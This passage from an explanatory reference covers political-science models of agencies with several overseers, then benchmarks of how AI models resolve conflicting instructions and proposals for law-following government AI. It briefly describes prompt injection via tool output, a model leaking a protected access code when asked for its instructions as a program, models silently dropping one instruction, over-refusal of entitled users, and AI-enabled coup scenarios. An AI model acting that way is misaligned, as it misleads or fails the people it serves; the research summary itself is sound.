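In these models everyone wants more of the same thing, but public authorities often want opposite things. Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, analyse which policies an agency can adopt in that case without its principals overturning them. They use a spatial model, which places policies and preferences on a line.

Suppose a line from 0 to 100 shows how strictly an agency regulates an industry. The President prefers 20, the House of Representatives 40 and the Senate 70, and each likes a policy less the further it is from its own preferred point. They can overturn the agency's policy only if all three agree on a new law.

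If the agency chooses 10, all three would rather have 20, so they can agree on a law. If it chooses 80, all three would rather have 70. But if it chooses 55, the President will block anything stricter and the Senate will block anything laxer. The same is true of every policy from 20 to 70, so the agency can safely choose whichever it likes best in that range. The House makes no difference because its preferred policy lies between the other two. If all three preferred 40, the agency would have no freedom, despite still having three principals.

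If an election brings in a president who prefers 50, the House becomes the most lenient of the three, and the safe range shrinks to between 40 and 70. An agency that had chosen 30 can then expect a new law, so it may as well move to 40 itself, while an agency that had chosen 65 doesn't have to do anything. The election changes policy at only one of the two agencies, even though the new president has the same legal powers over both.

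A court can also narrow the range without anyone's agreement. Suppose judges hold that the agency's statute allows nothing stricter than 55. An agency that prefers 65 will then choose 55. The Senate would change the statute to allow 65, but the President would refuse, so the same disagreement that protected the agency now protects the judges. The judges could instead rule out everything between 25 and 45, which would leave a gap in the middle of the range. They might do this if a statute offers two methods of regulation but doesn't allow a mixture of them.

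| Situation | Safe policies | Agency that prefers 30 chooses | Agency that prefers 65 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| President at 20 | 20 to 70 | 30 | 65 |
| President at 50 | 40 to 70 | 40 | 65 |
| President at 20, court forbids anything above 55 | 20 to 55 | 30 | 55 |
| President at 20, court forbids anything between 25 and 45 | 20 to 25 and 45 to 70 | 25 | 65 |

The court's role shows why counting principals can be misleading. Adding a body whose consent is needed to overturn a policy either widens the agency's freedom or leaves it unchanged, while adding one that can stop the agency by itself narrows that freedom. A president who can dismiss the agency's head at will has this second power. He can insist on 20, and Congress can't restore a stricter policy without his signature. This reduces the agency's freedom without giving Congress any more control over it.

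The example leaves out the American rule that two-thirds of each chamber can override a president's veto. If enough members wanted a policy of at least 30, the safe range would start at 30 instead of 20. But Congress has little time for legislation, and many policies outside the range probably survive because nobody gets round to overturning them.

### Why each overseer leaves the checking to the others

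Principals can lose control of an agency even when they agree. Gailmard gives the example of a Customs Service project to check agricultural imports. The agriculture committees in Congress want it because it protects farming, and the intelligence committees want it because it might prevent terrorism. All of them want the project done well and cheaply.

In his model, two such committees can see what a project costs but not how much of the cost the agency could have avoided, so an inefficient agency can blame difficult circumstances. Each committee can pay for an audit that may reveal the truth, and both learn the result whichever one pays for it. Each then decides separately how to reward or punish the agency.

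If the committees don't learn the agency's true costs, the agency makes less effort than it would for a single overseer. Any overseer who doesn't know the costs demands somewhat less, to avoid overpaying an agency that only pretends its costs are high. Two overseers acting separately each make this adjustment, so the term for it in Gailmard's equation doubles, much as the risk term did for the laboratory's sponsors. If the committees do learn the true costs, the agency makes as much effort for two as it would for one.

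Somebody has to pay for the audit. Suppose an audit costs 10 and is certain to reveal the truth. The information is worth 6 to each of two committees, and the one that pays also gets publicity worth 1. A committee that audits alone spends 10 to gain 7, so neither does it, although the audit would be worth 13 to the two together. Oversight fails in this way only when the audit costs between 7 and 13. If it cost less, one committee would buy it alone, and if it cost more, it would not be worth buying.

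This helps explain why scholars have long disagreed about congressional oversight. Some have described it as Congress's neglected function, while others have found that it works reasonably well. Both can be right, because the same committees may thoroughly check matters that take little effort to review and ignore those that take more.

Better audits widen the range of prices at which oversight fails, because the more an audit reveals, the more it benefits the committee that didn't pay, and a committee ignores the other's benefit when it decides whether to pay for an audit. Sometimes a better audit leaves the committees worse off. For example, suppose the information is worth 200 to each committee, an audit costs 49, and neither committee would gain publicity from it.

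- If each audit has a 50% chance of success, a second audit raises the chance that somebody finds the truth from 50% to 75%. That is worth 50 to the committee paying for it, so both committees audit.
- If each audit has a 60% chance of success, a second audit raises the chance from 60% to 84%. That is worth only 48, so one committee stops auditing. The chance of finding the truth is now 60%, which is less than it was with the worse audits.

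Committees that specialise in oversight don't solve the problem either. A committee that also writes laws has an extra reason to investigate, because it can use what it learns in its own proposals. Gailmard cites the political scientist Joel Aberbach, who found that oversight committees had the least developed information networks of the three kinds of committee he compared. This fits the model, though Gailmard calls the evidence only suggestive.

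Party leaders could assign the work of investigating, or committees could trade it for favours. Congress could also make investigation easier for everyone, and Gailmard suggests this may be one reason it greatly expanded committee staff in 1946. He assumes artificially few overseers and audits, and news of an audit may reach other committees late or not at all. But the argument requires only that checking takes effort and that others benefit from it, and both conditions are common.

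### What nearly 2,000 federal executives reported

In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress let 108 committees and subcommittees oversee the new Department of Homeland Security. The official commission on the attacks had recommended a single committee in each chamber. The commission's leaders later complained to Congress that oversight was still fractured.

Clinton, Lewis and Selin, in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, tested whether this kind of overlap weakens Congress. In 2007 and 2008 they tried to survey all 6,690 federal executives who ran or administered a programme. A third of them, from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least part of the survey, and 1,926 completed it. At the time, George W. Bush, a Republican, was President, and the Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress.

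Survey respondents rated how much influence the White House, congressional committees and some other groups had over policy in their agency. They also reported how many committees actively oversaw the agency, with the answers grouped as none, one or two, three or four, and so on up to nine or more. The researchers subtracted each respondent's rating of the committees from their rating of the White House, giving a score that could range from −4, if Congress dominated completely, to +4, if the White House did.

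Executives who reported more committees also reported less congressional influence relative to the White House. In a comparison of 95 agencies, each step up in the number of committees, such as from one or two to three or four, was associated with a 0.22-point rise in the White House's relative influence, after controlling for the agency's ideology, range of tasks, importance to Bush's agenda and several other features. Going from no committees to nine or more was associated with a rise of about one point. One point is the difference between rating both branches' influence as "a good bit" and rating the White House's as "a good bit" but Congress's as only "some".

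This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.11, and agencies differ in ways that controls cannot fully capture. The researchers therefore also compared executives within the same agency. In the Defense Department, for example, people in the more political offices reported seven or eight committees on average, while people in quieter ones, such as logistics, reported three or four. The same pattern appeared, but each step now corresponded to a difference of only about 0.07 points. The direction of the finding is fairly well supported. The effect is modest, and probably closer to the smaller estimate, which comes from comparing people in the same agency.

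Cause and effect could run the other way, if committees became more active wherever the White House was gaining influence. The researchers found no sign of this. Executives who said White House involvement was growing did not report more committees. House and Senate rules also fix most committees' responsibilities in the short run.

They repeated the analysis using the influence of "Democrats in Congress" instead of the committees' influence and got almost the same result. This counts against the hope that party leaders will coordinate the overseers, at least in that Congress. Stronger parties in other legislatures may coordinate them better.

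### What the survey can and cannot separate

A large advantage of surveys over counting hearings and laws is that executives can report pressures that never reach the public record. An agency that expects trouble may change its policy before Congress does anything, like the agency that moved from 30 to 40 in the spatial model. Congress would then have influence without any visible activity, and a busy committee may only be reacting to an agency that has ignored it. But executives may be wrong about who influences them, and Democratic and Republican executives may notice different things. The researchers controlled for respondents' political views, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

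The survey also measured *relative* influence. An agency whose executives rated Congress a point lower than the White House might be under firm presidential control, or it might be ignoring both branches, and Congress slightly more. The finding is therefore better evidence of which principal has more influence than of whether the agency evades control. On its own, it doesn't show that agencies with several principals are harder to control.

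The researchers tried to tell whether disagreement or free-riding weakened Congress. For 30 agencies, they used voting records to place the relevant committees on a scale from liberal to conservative, together with the agencies' career staff. Executives in each agency had named 11 committees on average, from 3 at the National Labor Relations Board to 21 at the Department of Agriculture. In 25 of the 30 agencies, at least one committee was more liberal than the career staff and at least one was more conservative. Almost any policy change would therefore have met opposition from some committee, as in Hammond and Knott's model.

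When Clinton and colleagues compared the two explanations statistically, the spread of the committees' views had no detectable effect, but the number of committees still did. This slightly favours Gailmard over Hammond and Knott. The test is weak, as they acknowledge, because nearly every agency in the group had many committees, and those committees disagreed. It also can't distinguish free-riding from the difficulty of getting eleven committees to agree.

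Executives in independent commissions reported far more congressional influence than other executives did, by about 0.8 points. Repeating the survey now could help explain why, because many commissioners have since lost their job protection through *Trump v. Slaughter*, while the same committees still oversee them. The difference should shrink if it came from that protection, but mostly remain if it came from the kind of work that commissions do.

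### Other agencies and other kinds of accountability

The political scientist Andrew Whitford has studied how rival principals compete to control the Environmental Protection Agency. Clinton and colleagues cite his work among several studies for the argument that a divided Congress is at a disadvantage against a president, who can take a single position. The agency suits such a study because its executives reported some of the highest numbers of overseeing committees in the survey. Studying one agency also avoids comparing people who do very different work, such as environmental inspectors and labour statisticians. But environmental policy divides American politicians more sharply than most subjects, so competition to control the agency may be unusually fierce.

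Many local governments have a similar problem without separate branches of government. Bart Voorn and colleagues have applied the multiple-principals model to bodies that several municipalities own jointly. If ten towns own a waste company in equal shares, and a €20,000 review would save the company €100,000, each town would gain €10,000, so none has a reason to pay for the review alone. Unlike the House and the President, the towns can create an owners' board, let it decide by majority vote and charge the cost to all ten. The company then has something closer to a single principal, provided that the towns use the board and don't each give the director separate instructions.

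Jonathan Koppell described a different difficulty in 2005, which he named "multiple accountabilities disorder". His case was ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. He argued that people who called for it to be more accountable meant at least five different things:

- **Transparency:** it should reveal what it has done.
- **Liability:** it should suffer consequences for bad performance.
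- **Controllability:** it should do what its principal wants.
- **Responsibility:** it should follow the rules.
- **Responsiveness:** it should meet the needs of the people it serves.

An organisation can improve on one of these by doing worse on another. It might obey a principal by bending a rule, or follow the rule and leave its users without help. Koppell worried that an organisation that tried to satisfy everyone in turn would end up satisfying nobody.

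The formal models leave this out. They assume that every principal judges the agent by how close it comes to some result. But a court may judge an agency by whether it acted lawfully, while a minister judges it by whether it carried out the policy, and a compromise between the two may satisfy neither. However, ICANN is only one organisation, so it can't show how common the problem is. It is also a private non-profit body, and an unusually wide range of people think it should answer to them.

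More recent work suggests that researchers should also look at what an agency is able to do. In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, Bednar (2025) argues that a president's power over policy requires both the ability to direct the agency and capable, experienced agency staff who know the subject and how to make policy. He criticises scholars for usually assuming, without much testing, that agencies have such staff. He writes about the presidency, not rivalry between principals, but the point applies to rivalry too. A principal who gets rid of every rival but loses the agency's experts in the process will have complete authority over an organisation that can do little. Likewise, an agency that disappoints all its principals may be short of staff, and researchers who look only at the number of principals will mistake this for a loss of control.

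### The case for having several overseers

Political scientists have also long defended overlap. Two committees with different interests may examine different parts of an agency's work, keep their own sources and notice problems that a single committee would miss. In Gailmard's example, if two independent audits each succeed half the time, at least one will find the truth three times out of four. A single committee could pay for both audits, but it might send the same people to ask the same questions. The benefit depends on the overseers working independently and on each doing the work, which free-riding makes less likely.

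Overseers with opposite biases can also correct one another. A regulator who cares too much about low electricity prices and another who cares too much about clean air may produce a better balance together than either would alone. Each will weaken the incentives the other gives the company, but that is an improvement if a single biased regulator would have pushed the company hard in the wrong direction.

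The strongest reason to have several overseers is probably to protect against capture, in which an industry or a political faction gains control of an overseer. If an agency's only overseer is captured, the agency has nobody else to answer to. If each of three overseers had a 20% chance of being captured, independently of the others, the chance of all three being captured would be 0.8%.

But that figure applies only if a single honest overseer can expose or stop wrongdoing alone. If all three must agree before anyone can act, one captured overseer is enough to protect the agency, and the chance that at least one is captured is 49%, compared with 20% for a single overseer. The same industry will also often lobby all three, so their chances of capture aren't independent, which makes the first figure too optimistic and the 49% too pessimistic.

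Whoever designs an agency with several principals has to decide which powers each principal may use alone. It is usually safe to let each of them inspect files or ask a court to stop an unlawful act, because one honest principal is then enough. The power to set the agency's goals is harder to assign. If three principals can each set them alone, the agency receives three sets of orders, but if all three must agree, the agency can often do as it likes until they do.

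## How do current AI systems handle conflicting instructions?

A language model can also receive instructions from several parties at once, and its developer has to decide in advance whose should prevail. The usual method is an instruction hierarchy, a fixed ranking of instruction sources, which researchers at OpenAI formalised in 2024. The model's developer ranks highest. The company that builds a product on the model ranks second and gives its instructions in a system message, a text at the start of the conversation that users don't normally see. Users rank third, and web pages, files and the output of software tools rank lowest because attackers can hide orders in them. The hierarchy resembles *lex superior*, but it has no rule of competence, so a higher source prevails whatever the subject.

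Models vary greatly in how well they follow even this simple ranking. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 model configurations five times each on a set of cases that included 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asked for something the system message had forbidden, such as a particular word. In others, the user set an ordinary task and a tool's output contained a contrary instruction. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models obeyed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but the user over the tool output only 69.6% of the time. When the user contradicted the system message, models were worst at respecting limits on which tools they could use. The best configurations nearly always respected a clear ranking, but an office can't assume that the model it buys will do so.

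### Two instructions of equal rank

The hierarchy doesn't resolve conflicts between instructions from the same level. These can arise when two colleagues share one conversation or when a company's system message contradicts itself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have chosen different rules for these cases.

When instructions at the same level of authority conflict, OpenAI's models should follow an explicit instruction over an implied one, and then a later one over an earlier one, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version of the company's public rules for its models. If two of OpenAI's own top-level principles conflict, the model should instead default to inaction, according to the April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026, but these rules probably still apply.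 The changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't concern conflicts between instructions, though OpenAI also made a few small edits that it didn't describe.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names Claude's principals as Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. Under *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, if an operator gives two conflicting instructions and one is more permissive than the other, Claude should lean towards the more cautious one. Anthropic also allows for users who have authority over different matters, such as one who is in charge of a project's design and another who allocates its resources. This is close to the legal idea of competence, although the operator would normally have to tell Claude which user is in charge of what.

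OpenAI's tie-breaker is a form of *lex posterior*, the principle that a later law overrides an earlier one. It suits two instructions from one person, but not a conflict between two people who both have user-level authority, because either could win by repeating their instruction.

The cautious rule avoids that race, but it favours whoever forbids something over whoever requires it. If a court orders an agency to release a file and a minister wants it withheld, withholding it looks more cautious, so the rule would favour the minister even though the court's order binds the agency. The rule also works only if one side is recognisably more cautious, and in the mifepristone case each side thought the other's preferred outcome would do irreversible harm.

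Neither developer wrote its rule for resolving conflicting instructions with rival public authorities in mind, and a general duty to obey the law doesn't resolve these conflicts either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules no developer or user can override are mostly prohibitions, including one on breaking the law. If a court and a minister give conflicting orders that the agency is legally required to obey, a model could violate that prohibition whichever order it follows. OpenAI also advises models to avoid irreversible actions where they can, which might at least gain some time.

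These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow them. Training can lag behind changes to the rules, teach something unintended or miss unusual cases.

### Which line wins when nobody states a ranking

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested what models do when they receive conflicting instructions, usually without any statement of which should take priority. AI agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote 1,080 scenarios from a written guide, and the researchers reviewed every batch. Most scenarios have up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together. In one, a model has to produce data, and five instructions each require a different style of capitals and underscores in the field names. The instructions come from the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output and a note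 saved from an earlier session. The researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the order of the instructions and how the model received them, to separate the effect of position from that of the source.

They ran 14 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and used a computer program to score nearly 1.9 million replies. Where possible, they ran each model both with and without "thinking", where it writes out its reasoning before answering. The percentages below are shares of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions, and each range covers all the models and settings in a family.

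| Model family | First of two lines wins, same message | First of two lines wins, separate messages | Operator's policy wins when it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

When lines within one message conflict, models usually follow the first, which is the reverse of *lex posterior*, the rule that a later law overrides an earlier one. Across separate messages, this preference weakens or disappears, and in most of the Qwen results the model follows the later message. The gpt-oss models split almost evenly between a user's instruction and a saved note in a separate message, although OpenAI's published tie-breaker favours the later one.

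The last column is more worrying for anyone who puts an office's standing rules in the system message. The Qwen models usually followed whatever came later instead of the operator's policy. On tasks that involved using a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed the policy less often when it was in the real system message than when the same words were in a labelled user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. These models also receive their tool descriptions in the system message, next to the policy, which may be part of the cause, but the experiment could not separate the two effects.

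The gpt-oss figures are also inflated because they leave out replies that followed neither instruction. When Laddha and colleagues counted those replies, the larger gpt-oss model followed the operator's policy 51% of the time and the smaller one 35%.

A model can also respond to authority that someone merely claims. Laddha and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the system role did. An official can phone to verify who sent a letter, but a model that relies on wording can't verify a sender unless its designers give it a way to do so.

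### Ranks written into the instructions

A developer could try to remove the uncertainty by labelling every instruction with its rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tests this with ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. About half are short programming problems, each with 12 instructions on style. One instruction might require two-space indentation, another four spaces and a third tabs. Each instruction is numbered, and when instructions conflict, the model should obey the one with the lowest number. The researchers assigned the numbers at random, so neither an instruction's position nor its content reveals its rank.

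Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, with 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%.

These scores understate how often models follow individual instructions, because a model fails a task if it breaks even one of the winning instructions. Programming tasks have six winning instructions on average. A model that obeyed each one 92% of the time, independently, and always wrote working code would pass only about 61% of the tasks. GPT-5.4's best result on the programming half was 60.9%, with reasoning effort set to high, compared with 15.5% without any reasoning.

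A second experiment gives better evidence that conflicts themselves lower performance. Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the programming tasks with the same number of winning instructions. The easiest had six ranks and no conflicts, and the hardest had 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts. From the easiest version to the hardest, scores fell by 6.8 percentage points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B and by 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of that drop may come from longer prompts, since the harder versions also contained more instructions in total.

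Models were also sensitive to how the ranks were written. In an alternative notation, each instruction had a score and the highest score won. On the programming tasks, this notation lowered GPT-5.4's result by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8 points, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 2.3. When the researchers changed the scores by up to three without altering their order, at least 8% of the outcomes flipped between pass and fail in five of six models. Some of those would probably have flipped anyway if the same test had been run twice. Still, the models evidently relied on more than the order of the ranks, which was all they needed to decide which instruction to follow.

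Under ManyIH-Bench's rules, if two conflicting instructions have the same rank, the later one wins. But this never happens in the benchmark's tasks, so the scores don't show whether models can apply the rule.

### People with different authority

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Muses-Bench, which represents authority as most organisations do, through people and posts. Each simulated employee has a job title and an authority level from 1 to 10. In one example, a chief executive tells an AI system to halt the development of new models and draft a company-wide announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue development and post updates on a personal blog. The AI system must list the requests it accepts and refuses, taking account of both authority and the company's overall interests.

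A model loses points on this list both for accepting requests it should have refused and for refusing ones it should have accepted. Suppose two of four requests are valid. A model that accepts three, including both valid ones, scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 80%. If it accepts one valid request and nothing else, it scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 67%. A separate score measures whether the model carries out the accepted requests correctly, for example by keeping a report within 100 words.

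| Model | Choosing the right requests | Carrying them out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.8 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 68.2 | 88.4 |

Choosing which requests to follow and carrying them out are different skills. Grok 3 Mini often chose the wrong requests but usually completed the ones it chose, while the small model Qwen3-4B did the opposite. An office would find Grok's kind of failure harder to detect, because a competent report looks like good work even if it was written for the wrong person.

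Conflict between users also made models worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol carried them out correctly 94.2% of the time when the users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. GLM-5.3 dropped only from 94.2% to 91.2%, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%.

These results are much better than those from ManyIH-Bench, partly because a chief executive's seniority is easy to recognise, whereas a random number from 1 to 12 has no meaning outside the task. Another reason is that Muses-Bench gives credit for a partly correct choice. The two sets of scores are therefore compatible, but the Muses-Bench results are the better guide to an ordinary office with a clear chain of command.

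### Noticing, ranking and acting

To handle conflicting instructions well, a model has to notice the conflict, work out which source ranks higher, and act on that ranking. Most tests score only the final reply, so they don't show which step failed. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) looks for the point of failure in the reasoning that models write before they answer.

They sorted the failures slightly differently, into three categories. A model failed at *identification* if its reasoning left out or misstated the instruction it should have obeyed. It failed at *resolution* if it found that instruction but missed the conflict or ranked the sources wrongly. It failed at *realisation* if it reasoned correctly but still disobeyed the instruction.

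In their test conversations, a user's last request contradicted the system message, and the researchers inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the two. Longer conversations generally led to more failures, but the cause depended on the model and the task:

- On rules about format and wording, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B increasingly lost track of the system message as the conversation grew.
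- On tasks such as protecting a password, Qwen3.6-35B usually found the relevant instructions and then resolved the conflict wrongly.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on those security tasks mostly at the last step.

In one example of such a last-step failure, the system message contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked for the system's instructions in the form of a computer program. The model's reasoning included a reminder that the code must stay secret, but its program contained the code. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have passed this model. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it as such.

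Another of their experiments suggests that noticing a conflict is often easier than resolving it. The researchers instructed Gemma-4-31B in the system message to answer only in English, and the user later asked for a reply in French. With one exchange between the two instructions, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. But when the researchers asked it separately whether the user's request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it almost always answered correctly.

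They used this to build a remedy in which a second run of the model looks only for conflicts. It either warns the first run or checks a draft reply and sends it back for correction. Across Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the better of these checks removed between 81% and 99% of the failures on format and wording. It worked less well against attackers who adapted to it, removing 45% of GPT-5.3's failures compared with 86% under fixed attacks. The higher figures are probably the relevant ones for accidental conflicts between honest authorities.

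Models can often detect a conflict when asked, but they rarely mention one unprompted. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions also flagged the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for set keywords, so they may have missed some unusual wordings. The count also leaves out replies that followed neither instruction, which might include some that stopped to ask. Even so, these models usually obey one instruction and drop the other without saying so. An American naval officer who did that would break the navy's rules on reporting such conflicts.

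### Which models the results cover

| Study | Sources in conflict | What determines the right answer | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCauley and colleagues | System message, user, tool output | The standard hierarchy | 32 configurations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Labelled lines in one message | Random rank numbers | 13, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Employees of one company | Authority levels and the company's interests | 26, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 |
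| Laddha and colleagues | Operator, configuration file, user, tool, saved note | Nothing, except in one experiment with numbered priorities | 14 open-weight models, the largest with 122 billion parameters |
| Kariyappa and Suh | System message and user | The standard hierarchy | Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plus GPT-5.3 for the remedies |

Newer models would probably do better on some of these tests. In Muses-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 74.4 for choosing the right requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 96.9. The ManyIH-Bench results predate GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't show the limit of what current systems can do. But newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on the same Muses-Bench measure and its successor, GPT-5.2, only 57.1, so an office that upgrades its model has to test again.

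Laddha and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial systems, so it is less certain that those systems also choose silently between conflicting instructions or favor the first line. Their experiment with numbered priorities suggests that extra reasoning helps models follow the stated priority. The largest Qwen 3.5 model did so in 95% of the replies that chose an option with thinking on, compared with 76% with it off.

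### Rank in a company and authority in law

None of these five studies uses instructions from courts, ministers or legislatures. The closest any of them comes to legal competence is in a second part of Muses-Bench, where a model guards confidential records such as a salary database. An HR director may see the salaries but an engineer may not, because access depends on a list of who may use that resource, not on general seniority. Some simulated employees lie about being authorised or pretend to be somebody else.

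Models tended to do well at either protecting restricted information or serving people entitled to it, but not both. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked restricted information, scoring 99.9 for security, but it scored only 60.4 for answering people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more useful, at 84.1, but less secure, at 91.1. Its security score started at 99.7 in the first round of conversation and fell over ten rounds of continued requests. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9. A public office would need both, because an AI that turns away everyone it has doubts about would refuse lawful orders along with unlawful ones.

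Even here, the test's designers decide who may see what, and the model has to apply their decision. Yang and colleagues warn that their fixed ranking is a feature of the test, not a recommendation, and that real authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent. High scores on these benchmarks therefore show that a model follows a ranking it has been given, which is different from legal judgement. Captain Little had both the Act and the Secretary's letter and knew who had issued each, but he had to work out whether the President had the power to order that particular seizure, and none of these benchmarks tests that.

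## How should an AI that serves an office choose between lawful orders?

Developers can train an AI system to follow a ranking of instructions, but someone must first decide the ranking, and the law only partly settles it for public offices. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several designs for systems that obey the law as well as the people they work for, but these proposals mostly concern illegal orders and give little help when two lawful orders conflict. The rules that human officials already follow suggest a fuller answer.

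### What law-following AI leaves open

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define a law-following AI as one that refuses to follow illegal orders or to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, point out that the ordinary law of agency likewise obliges an agent to obey only lawful orders. If two conflicting orders are both lawful, this rule requires the system to obey both, which it cannot do.

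The part of the proposal most relevant to conflicting orders is its treatment of unsettled law, since conflicting authorities often disagree about what a statute means. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for a system to work out its duties. It could interpret the legal texts itself, but it might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which they find more appealing because it ties the system to a human authority.

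Predicting how a court would rule has limits too. Many rules that bind the executive branch will probably never come before a court, and a capable system might predict a favourable ruling for bad reasons, such as its ability to hide the evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with federal judges who apply state law and have to predict how the state's highest court would rule. Those judges may not base their predictions on a state judge's willingness to take bribes, and an AI system's predictions would need similar restrictions.

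A prediction is also only a probability, so a designer has to decide how much legal risk the system may take. O'Keefe and colleagues think the acceptable risk is probably not zero. But a risk limit works only if the system can safely do nothing, which may be impossible when two orders conflict. Suppose a system must refuse any action with more than a 20% chance of being illegal, and it predicts a 55% chance that a court would require an agency to pay a grant. Paying then has a 45% chance of being illegal and withholding a 55% chance, so the system must refuse to do either. But refusing to pay is the same as withholding, so the system ends up with the option that is more likely to be illegal.

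### Other proposals for government AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal. Under its candidate rules, government AI would comply with the law, serve no party, and if possible follow only orders that match its institution's official purposes. The last rule would help define an AI that serves an office, because it rules out writing the minister's campaign speeches. It is less useful for a disputed grant, since a budget office that wants to prevent waste and a court that wants the grant paid can both claim to serve the programme's purpose.

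Forethought discusses three ways of handling ambiguous rules and finds a danger in each:

- If the system follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, they gain power through intentions that nobody else can see in the text.
- If it predicts the rulings of a court or committee, that body could use it to stage a coup. Soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed all the powers of government for itself, but a system trained to defer to the court would obey.
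- If it relies on its own judgement, it may act on a loophole that no one had anticipated.

Forethought suggests a variant in which the system predicts what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but concedes that this is less well defined. It most firmly recommends searching for as many edge cases as possible and testing systems on them before deployment. Those cases should include conflicts between two lawful orders, but testers can't score the results until someone decides what the right answer is.

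In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should borrow the law's methods for resolving conflicts between rules and values. They leave open how a system should deal with law that is itself ambiguous or inconsistent. They also note that agency law sometimes obliges an agent to ask its principal for clarification. That is good advice when the agent has one principal, but if a court and a minister both clarify their orders, the orders may still conflict. The agent therefore also needs to find someone who can decide between them.

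The workshop proceedings record a similar criticism of law-following AI. AI agents work within a network of principals, the criticism goes, and a system that owes loyalty to many parties might do better by balancing those duties than by obeying commands. Most public offices do work within such a network, but an agency should not balance a court order against its other duties, because it must obey the order until a court lifts it.

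### A procedure for conflicting orders

The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis of legal rules that courts, armed forces and civil services already use. It has no track record with AI systems.

1. **Verify both orders.** The system confirms through a separate channel who issued each order, and identifies the law that lets that authority direct the office on this matter. It refuses a plainly illegal order, or one from somebody with no authority to give it.
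2. **Look for a way to obey both.** It compares what the orders require, for whom and by when, and works out the last moment at which it can still carry out each one.
3. **Apply the priority rules.** It obeys any court order in force that binds the office, but only as far as the order's terms go. Otherwise it prefers the higher-ranking source. It uses specificity and date only to choose between orders from the same authority.
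4. **Refer what remains in doubt.** It tells both authorities about the conflict, sends the question to whoever can decide it, and asks for more time.
5. **Preserve the choice.** Until an answer comes, it takes the step that is easiest to reverse, and states whose losses it is risking.
6. **Record the reasons.** It keeps the orders, the rule it applied, the messages it sent and the times.

The AI looks for a way to follow both orders before ranking them, because ranking makes one order lose some of its effect, which is often unnecessary. The use of specificity and date to rank orders is limited because those rules assume that both orders have the same author.

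Step 4 needs a definition of doubt. A workable definition treats the ranking as settled only if the system can cite an express provision or a court ruling that covers the case. A strong argument about what a court would probably decide isn't enough. This makes the system more cautious than a good lawyer, but it keeps the system from acting on the unorthodox readings that worry O'Keefe and colleagues.

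The record matters beyond later audits because, as Kolt and colleagues note, the legality of an agency's decision in American administrative law depends on the reasons the agency gave for it. A model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of how it reached its output, so the record should consist mainly of things that others can check, such as the text of a court order and the time the system read it. The workshop proceedings describe another possibility, software that lays out a legal argument as a graph so that a lawyer can inspect each step and the authority behind it.

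### A payments case

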